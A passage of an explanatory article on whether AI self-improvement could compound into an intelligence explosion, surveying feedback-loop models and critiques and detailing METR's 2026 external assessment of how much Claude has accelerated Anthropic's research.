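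Laboratories can also increase their compute. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. This creates a second feedback loop through the economy, which Cunningham and colleagues expect to be slower. It also depends on electricity, capital and public consent, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

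### Data beyond the human level

Developers have improved training data partly by filtering human writing and paying experts for demonstrations. Once a model is better than the experts, it has to produce better examples itself. Forethought expects this to be harder, but possible because a model can think for longer to write a better demonstration, and can often set and check problems it couldn't easily solve.

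A second data problem arises when AI invents new techniques. Models understand today's methods partly because they were trained on millions of tutorials, discussions and programs that use them. A method that AI had just invented might have only a handful of AI-written papers, which would be much less to learn from. A model might therefore match human researchers on existing techniques but fall behind them on techniques that AI invented.

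Forethought argues that neither problem would stop an acceleration, because each makes every step harder by roughly the same amount. If every doubling in the r = 2 example took 50% longer, the first three would take 18, 12.7 and 9 months, so each would still be shorter than the last.

This argument depends on the penalty staying constant. If each step were 50% harder than the one before, on top of the difficulty already in r, doublings would lengthen from 12 months to 12.7 and then 13.5. Forethought expects a roughly constant penalty because every new technique starts without a library of examples. But nobody has observed several such steps, so this remains a guess.

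The largest penalties would disappear if AI discovered a way to learn from as few examples as people need. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that optimists expect automated research to produce such a method within months, but adds that the method will probably require new paradigms. A shortage of data could also delay the start of self-improvement. Forethought concedes that there is plenty of data on coding but much less that demonstrates good research taste.

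### The time each generation takes

The basic model treats every improvement as helping AI research immediately. In practice, a better training method does little for AI researchers until developers have used it to train a new model and put that model to work. Ord calls the time to complete one loop the "generation time" and shows that it changes which kinds of growth are possible.

His main result is that growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit. Generation times that keep halving, like the doubling times in Yudkowsky's 1996 example, meet the first condition. Generation times of a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on don't meet it, because their total has no limit even though they also approach zero.

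If generation time has a minimum, infinite growth is impossible no matter how much each generation improves. With a minimum of three months, for example, there can be at most four generations a year. Eth and Davidson suggest that AI could keep making training faster, but Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops take only seconds, such as an agent rewriting the software that organises its own work, but they change only a small part of the system and would probably soon run out of improvements. Better pretraining takes months, and new methods of making chips can take decades.

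Finite growth can still be very fast. If a measure of AI ability grew by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, and so on up to 120% in the twelfth, it would rise about 310-fold in a year, yet growth that accelerates this way would never reach infinity at a finite date. Ord's result therefore rules out infinite growth by a finite date more than it rules out a dangerous acceleration. He expects that progress could speed up as machines replace people in the loop, settle into very rapid exponential growth when generation times reach their minimum, and finally level off. He suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their generation times.

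A measure can reach infinity without indicating unlimited intelligence. A system that gets 99% of tasks right makes an average of one mistake per 100 tasks, and one that gets 99.9% right makes one per 1,000. At 100%, the average number of tasks between mistakes is infinite, but the system has only become perfectly reliable at those tasks.

### Friction and repetition

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, accepts that models already help improve their successors but expects much of the potential gain to be lost. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he lists three assumptions behind a runaway loop: models can keep improving themselves, each model brings bigger improvements than the last, and the process doesn't lose efficiency as it continues. He thinks friction undermines all three, so progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

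One source of friction is that automated research tends to optimise a single score. A model that predicts text more accurately isn't always more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together without damaging what the model could already do. Lambert compares today's enthusiasm with the excitement about "AutoML" during his doctorate from 2017 to 2022. Researchers hoped it would automate the search for better network designs, but it never changed his job. He expects language models to do more than AutoML did, but not enough to replace the best researchers soon.

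Adding agents also brings diminishing returns. A researcher may gain a lot from running three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks for agents every day. Similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. People in a laboratory must still decide who gets expensive compute, and Lambert expects this to keep causing delays, even if they are small.

Naam reaches a similar conclusion about large groups of agents in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* They can solve many problems faster, but the gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly and may level off. By this account, adding agents increases speed more readily than it produces new abilities. Naam admits that there are fewer experiments than he would like. There is also at least one impressive counterexample. Many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes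 problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

Friction slows progress, but whether it stops an acceleration depends on its size and whether it grows. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes between the gain a better model could bring and the part that survives the whole development process. If a new model could make research 30% more productive but a laboratory captures only a third of that gain, productivity rises by 10%. With a constant loss of this kind, the loop can still accelerate, or it can fall below the threshold for acceleration. Lambert gives good reasons to expect losses but doesn't calculate how large they are.

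### The case for compounding

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) compares the problem with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. The crucial number was k, the average number of further neutrons each neutron produced. A burst of neutrons dies out if k is below 1 and keeps growing if k is above 1. In Chicago, k was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes.

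The reaction grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. The immediate neutrons alone gave a k of 0.9946, too low for growth. If they alone had brought k to 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. A small increase in a feedback loop's strength can therefore turn it from manageable to explosive, if the increase also removes the need to wait for a slow step. In AI, changes that need new chips are slow, while software changes can take effect much sooner.

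Yudkowsky describes both an optimistic and a pessimistic case. In the pessimistic case, returns are logarithmic, so 1,000 units of research might yield only 3 units of improvement (using base-10 logarithms). Reinvesting those 3 units raises the total to only about 3.001, and the process effectively stops. In an intermediate case, k is slightly above 1 and AI gradually speeds up growth as part of the wider economy.

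Yudkowsky's case for a much larger k begins with evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to modern humans didn't take ten times as long as the previous major step, so large gains in intelligence may not require exponentially more effort. He calls his version of this argument "incredibly oversimplified". Evolution shows that large gains were available to a process that began with ape brains, but the returns to improving a modern language model may be quite different. His second argument is that people have never been able to use their inventions to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could reinvest its gains in faster processing and better algorithms. This argument is stronger, but it shows only that a loop exists, not how large k is.

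More recent arguments rely on the number of automated researchers. Eth and Davidson expect a company that fully automates AI research to soon have orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Progress would then jump even before any further acceleration. They think that if r stayed above 1, much more advanced systems could follow within months without new chips.

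The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI research to follow mathematics, where models went from unreliable arithmetic in 2023 to solving a famous open problem in 2026. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes his argument that both fields have many easy discoveries open to anyone persistent enough to combine known methods. That may be true of much AI research, and it would explain rapid early gains. But a new training method is harder to check than a proof, because its value may remain uncertain until someone tries it at full scale. Making the easy discoveries quickly would also leave the harder ones for later.

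### How strong the loop is in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues offer the clearest calculation of whether the current loop could sustain an acceleration. It multiplies three numbers:

r × (extra research effort per unit of AI capability) × (extra capability per unit of software efficiency)

The loop keeps accelerating if the product is above 1. The value of r is set at 1 because efficiency and research effort had each been roughly tripling every year.

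They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into a single score. Multiplying training compute by 2.7 raises a model's ECI by about 6.5 points, and they assume that a 2.7-fold improvement in algorithms does the same. To keep the loop going at a steady rate, those 6.5 points must make research effort grow 2.7-fold. That is a continuous growth rate of about 15% per point (the natural log of 2.7, which is about 1, divided by 6.5).

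Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher, and by 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Because 9% is less than 15%, Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback is "not currently strong enough to generate a self-sustaining acceleration".

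The calculation uses the fourfold estimate, which the researchers think is very likely too high, so it is biased towards a strong loop. Technical workers in another survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would work out to only about 4% per point. But the result depends heavily on r. If efficiency really grew tenfold a year while effort tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7% per point, below the 9% figure.

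An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. Suppose the first ten points made staff 1.5 times as productive, and the last six raised that to four times. The average gain per point is still 9%, but each of the last six points added about 18%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say that the effect has been growing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. This suggests that AI had become much more useful there, but it doesn't show how much faster the research went.

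Naam thinks the loop is much weaker than Cunningham's figures imply. He estimates that it must become five to ten times stronger, which means it now has 10% to 20% of the strength it needs. Cunningham's figures put it at about 60% (9 divided by 15), so it would need to become only about 1.7 times stronger.

Naam bases part of his case on the gap between benchmarks and real research. Without help, OpenAI's models completed 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. At that rate, a model would finish a project requiring 20 such tasks in a row about 5% of the time, if it had no chance to correct a failure. Benchmark scores suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol should complete 80% of tasks that are around four hours long, about 16 times the length that OpenAI's models managed in practice. Naam accepts that the tasks are different but thinks a gap this large should make people cautious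 about forecasts based on benchmarks.

But this gap applies to agents working unsupervised, whereas people correct the agents in the current loop. The fourfold estimate from Anthropic's staff includes the effect of human help, but it is based on their impressions. Neither 60% nor 10–20% is a direct measurement, and Naam himself notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt an explosion is likely. According to Noahpinion, they find that AI progress has accelerated but that each further unit of progress has taken more resources, and their own model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This rise in resources is consistent with either outcome in the basic model, so what matters is whether AI's contribution grows faster than the resources needed.

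### What a weak loop can do

A loop can fall short of sustaining itself and still make progress much faster. Suppose people find an improvement worth 1 unit, and the loop returns a share k of every gain as a further gain. The total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

as long as k is below 1. At Naam's 10–20%, an improvement worth 1 unit eventually becomes worth between 1.11 and 1.25. At the roughly 60% implied by Cunningham's figures, it becomes worth about 2.5.

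In the second case, AI feedback would provide 1.5 of the 2.5 units of total gain. Successive gains would still shrink toward zero without more compute or new contributions from people. So even if outside measurements such as METR's show that AI has caused most of a laboratory's recent acceleration, the loop might still be too weak to continue without them.

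## Anthropic's research pace, measured from outside

Anthropic is the best-documented case of a laboratory whose models help build their successors. The company has published several measures of how much its Claude models contribute, and in late 2026 it let an outside organisation examine its internal records to see how much its research had sped up.

### Anthropic's own figures

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged into its shared software in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. That share doesn't show whether research is going faster. If a programmer who used to write 100 lines a day now writes 20 while Claude writes 80, Claude's share is 80% but the total output has not changed.

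In the second quarter of 2026, the average contributor merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024.

Anthropic also estimates that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and they may share Claude's blind spots about which contributions mattered. The pace of research is also hard to infer from this share, because a company gains less when Claude leads its easiest projects than when Claude leads projects that are holding up other work.

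Anthropic was more cautious about the effect on its overall progress. It attributed the gains behind Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, to human research. In the model's system card, it described the effect of AI as "well short of" a lasting doubling of its pace, and added that AI had sped up engineering more than research judgement. At that point, Anthropic's account fitted the weaker form of the bootstrap argument quite well, with models helping to build a better successor while people made the advances behind it.

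### From eight times the code to faster research

Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research. In a July 2026 note, Thomas Kwa of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated the actual increase in research. He says some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusions.

His simplest model is

researcher's total output = M^β

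where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, output rises 2.83 times. This assumes that AI gives no help with anything except code.

Researchers may also change how they spend their time. They will code for fewer hours if more code is of little use without more thinking and writing, and for more hours if code can replace much of their other work. Kwa found that such changes hardly affect the answer.

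| How well code can replace other work | Code written per hour, compared with before AI | Share of time now spent coding | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| Moderately | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| Very well | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

In every row, researchers produce eight times as much code. In the first row, AI has made coding extremely fast, but researchers spend little time on it because code no longer limits their progress. In the last row, AI has sped up coding much less, but researchers spend almost all their time on it.

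The estimate is more sensitive to how useful the extra code is. If AI mainly speeds up unimportant code, the gain falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 times. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, programmers with AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines for a task, though that figure was very imprecise. Correcting for it would cut the increase in lines of code from eightfold to 4.4-fold and the gain in research to around twofold. People also ask AI for programs they would never have bothered to write by hand, some of them barely useful. Allowing for these problems, Kwa's central estimate is a gain of about 2.5 times.

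That figure is for researchers, and a laboratory's progress also depends on compute. Kwa uses a suggestion from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that the pace of research is roughly

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If compute stays the same, making researchers 2.83 times as productive makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace requires making them 3.5 times as productive. So Anthropic could be right that its overall pace had not doubled, even if its researchers were getting well over twice as much done.

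Staff gave higher figures, with a median estimate of a fourfold increase in output in a March 2026 Anthropic survey. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that this is very unlikely to be true in the strictest sense, where AI would be as valuable as letting every employee work four hours for each hour that passed. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In METR's early experiment, programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower.

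### METR's criticism in May

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic also used a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In a review published in May, METR concluded that the survey was little evidence either way, because too few people had taken part, the possible answers were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

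METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because its own tests had found the model incapable of research in important areas, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in any of them. It would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only had the report.

METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the important possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do the research by itself. Anthropic's later figures supported that possibility. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, and about 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5.

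### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR published its own estimate on 5 November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff had worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and staff numbers, and measurements of how efficient the company's training methods had become. They also interviewed about 15 employees and met often with two who specialised in measuring how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

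METR started out sceptical of a clear acceleration, because improvements usually get harder to find and progress depends partly on how fast compute grows. It would have expected one only if some other input had grown remarkably.

Its main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In the forum post *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

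The estimate is higher than the one in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. METR calls them Models 2, 3 and 4, and Anthropic finished training them between July and October.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They based this on all the evidence they had, including some they could not publish. Others on the team disagreed, and METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3x or 3x.

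### Why METR credits AI

Compute had been growing all along, so it could be an alternative explanation for the acceleration only if it grew faster after October 2025 than before. If it tripled every year in both periods, it would contribute equally to progress in each. METR, which had seen the records, is confident that growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

METR is more tentative about what did cause the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, if Anthropic's pace has risen from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace would be 1.2 without it. METR thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI's share has grown since.

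The published evidence on Anthropic's research pace is mostly what employees told METR, and it is consistent with AI having doubled the pace. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls on the company's messaging system, people using the best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had said a few months earlier about Claude Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered them with little thought and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

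Ajeya Cotra writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that METR has other reasons for crediting AI, but that Anthropic redacted them. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the full version.

Employees also told METR that AI mainly speeds up research by assisting people. There were signs that models would soon contribute more on their own, but METR concluded that they could not yet make the most important contributions to training without people.

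### Redactions and other estimates

Outsiders cannot check most of the case, and this is its most serious weakness. In return for access, METR let Anthropic remove any non-public information from the report, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its broad conclusions and say where they rested on redacted material. It acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

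KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR does not accept payment for its work, but that AI companies give it access to their models. Even an impartial reviewer could misread the redacted evidence. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it.

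The evidence that is public gives quite different answers depending on the analysis.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 times |
| METR, from AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, from other analyses of the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with other laboratories' models included | 1.4 times |
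| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (plausibly 1.3 or 3) |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty within one way of analysing the scores. Lorica reports results from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis chosen, and 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

The AECI also relies on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Models have improved fastest at such tasks, partly because developers can train on them directly, so the index may overstate progress on other tasks. METR also warns that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary rate look fast by comparison.

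Some possible errors are in the opposite direction. METR saw signs that certain growth rates had risen again recently, and notes that the AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' practical usefulness.

METR found no sign that a shortage of compute or data, or a lack of better algorithms, would stop progress within 12 months. But it changed its mind about these bottlenecks several times as it learned more, and it has little confidence in its current view. Even if that view is right, a bottleneck could still slow progress, so the finding doesn't show that progress will be rapid.

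### Other explanations for the rise

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a running thread begun in 2024), suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may instead come from training models to reason by reinforcement learning, a gain OpenAI got a year earlier. Progress across the industry roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when companies began this training, and nearly all of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's pace didn't change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Coding agents were still poor in 2024, so nobody credited them with OpenAI's acceleration, and they may not explain Anthropic's similar one either.

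This is a good objection, and it may explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other laboratories' models. If OpenAI had already sped up by October 2025, including its models would raise the earlier rate and make the later change look smaller.

Anthropic had already released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so this explanation works only if the company did not use this kind of training on a large enough scale until months later, which is possible. METR also agrees that causes other than AI played a large part at first. The disagreement is about why the pace is still high. That should become clearer with time, because a better training method would raise the rate once, whereas help from AI should raise it again with each better model. The recent increases that METR noticed support the AI explanation, but they are still tentative.

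Another possibility is that the scores jumped once and then kept rising at about the same rate as before. Suppose a score rises by 15 points a year, and a new, larger model adds another 10 points at once. A line drawn through that year's scores could suggest a rate of 25 points a year, but the score would rise by only 15 the next year. Mythos Preview might have caused such a jump. Mowshowitz thinks this could explain the public models' scores, but not those of the unreleased models, which continued to improve quickly after Mythos.

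dprkay redrew METR's chart to test a mixture of the two. A jump with Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, matched the data quite well. This would still be a large acceleration, but smaller than 1.9. The calculation is informal, and with so few models on the chart, several explanations can fit about equally well.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled Anthropic's pace, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast.

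First, models improve through both more training compute and better algorithms, and AI has sped up progress only in algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a month. If the total doubles from two units to four while compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, triple what they did before.

Second, researchers need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling output on the same chips takes nine times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times under different assumptions. She raises her estimate to about ten because months of faster research have already used up some of the easier ideas.

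The required speed-up of ten times is close to the twelve times that employees reported, which Cotra finds striking. But the comparison is a weak test, because the overall pace depends on the square root of researchers' speed-up. With the same simple calculation, a reported speed-up of four times would give an overall pace of 1.5 times and twelve gives 2.2, both within METR's range of 1.3 to 3. The required speed-up is very uncertain for the same reason, since METR's range corresponds to researchers being anywhere from about 2.6 to 25 times as fast.

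Cotra argues that better models will speed up researchers further, and that if this compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. She expects this to be faster than most outside forecasts, including the *AI 2027* team's forecasts (*AI 2027* is a scenario of rapid AI progress). The extrapolation assumes that the feedback loop is strong enough to sustain itself, which a single doubling cannot establish.

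### Anthropic's threshold and its reply

The size of the acceleration also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

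METR's figures make that plausible but don't prove it. METR compares the current pace with a baseline, the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. If Anthropic progressed faster in an earlier period, or if the baseline period was unusually slow, the company could now be progressing twice as fast as the baseline and still be below the threshold.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, which covered the models the company had in mid-July. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It also finds that the public version of the report understated the acceleration.

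Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, replied on the day METR published its findings. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his post. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that AI was speeding up research, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

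His safety argument is a reasonable basis for withholding a description of a new training method. It is a weaker basis for withholding evidence that shows only how much AI contributed, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material is like that. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress ask to see the full report.

### People and AI together

Anthropic's later models scored higher than the earlier models that helped build them, so the earlier models' ability did not limit how capable the later ones could be. A score can rise because a model solves familiar problems more reliably or because it solves new ones, and outsiders cannot tell from the AECI in which of these senses the models became smarter. The tests are outside signals. Anthropic has kept secret exactly what sped up its research, so outsiders cannot trace particular improvements to the signals that produced them.

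A defender of the bootstrap argument can reply that people supplied whatever the builder lacked. Suppose Anthropic's researchers would have found ten improvements in a year by themselves but found twenty with Claude's help. If they would have found the same twenty in two years without Claude, then Claude contributed only speed, and nothing in the successor came from an ability above Claude's own.

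That may be true, but it makes the argument much less important. Twenty improvements produce a better model than ten, so by the end of the year Anthropic has a successor it wouldn't otherwise have had. Claude's help can make the next model more capable even if Claude never has an idea its colleagues couldn't have had. Yudkowsky's test is whether a better builder noticeably changes when the next model arrives. If METR is right about the cause, this loop is strong by that test.

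People are still part of the loop. METR compared people who had powerful AI with people who had much weaker AI or none, and found that the first group was probably about twice as fast. Nobody has measured how fast Claude would work alone. If people still make the most important contributions, removing them might slow research to a fraction of its old pace, however much Claude speeds it up while they are there.

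A doubled pace also might not last. If Claude stopped getting more useful, and compute and staff grew no faster than before, Anthropic's progress would gradually fall back towards its old rate as the easier ideas ran out. A pace that stayed doubled through 2027 without faster growth in compute or staff would therefore be evidence that each new model was still helping more than the last.
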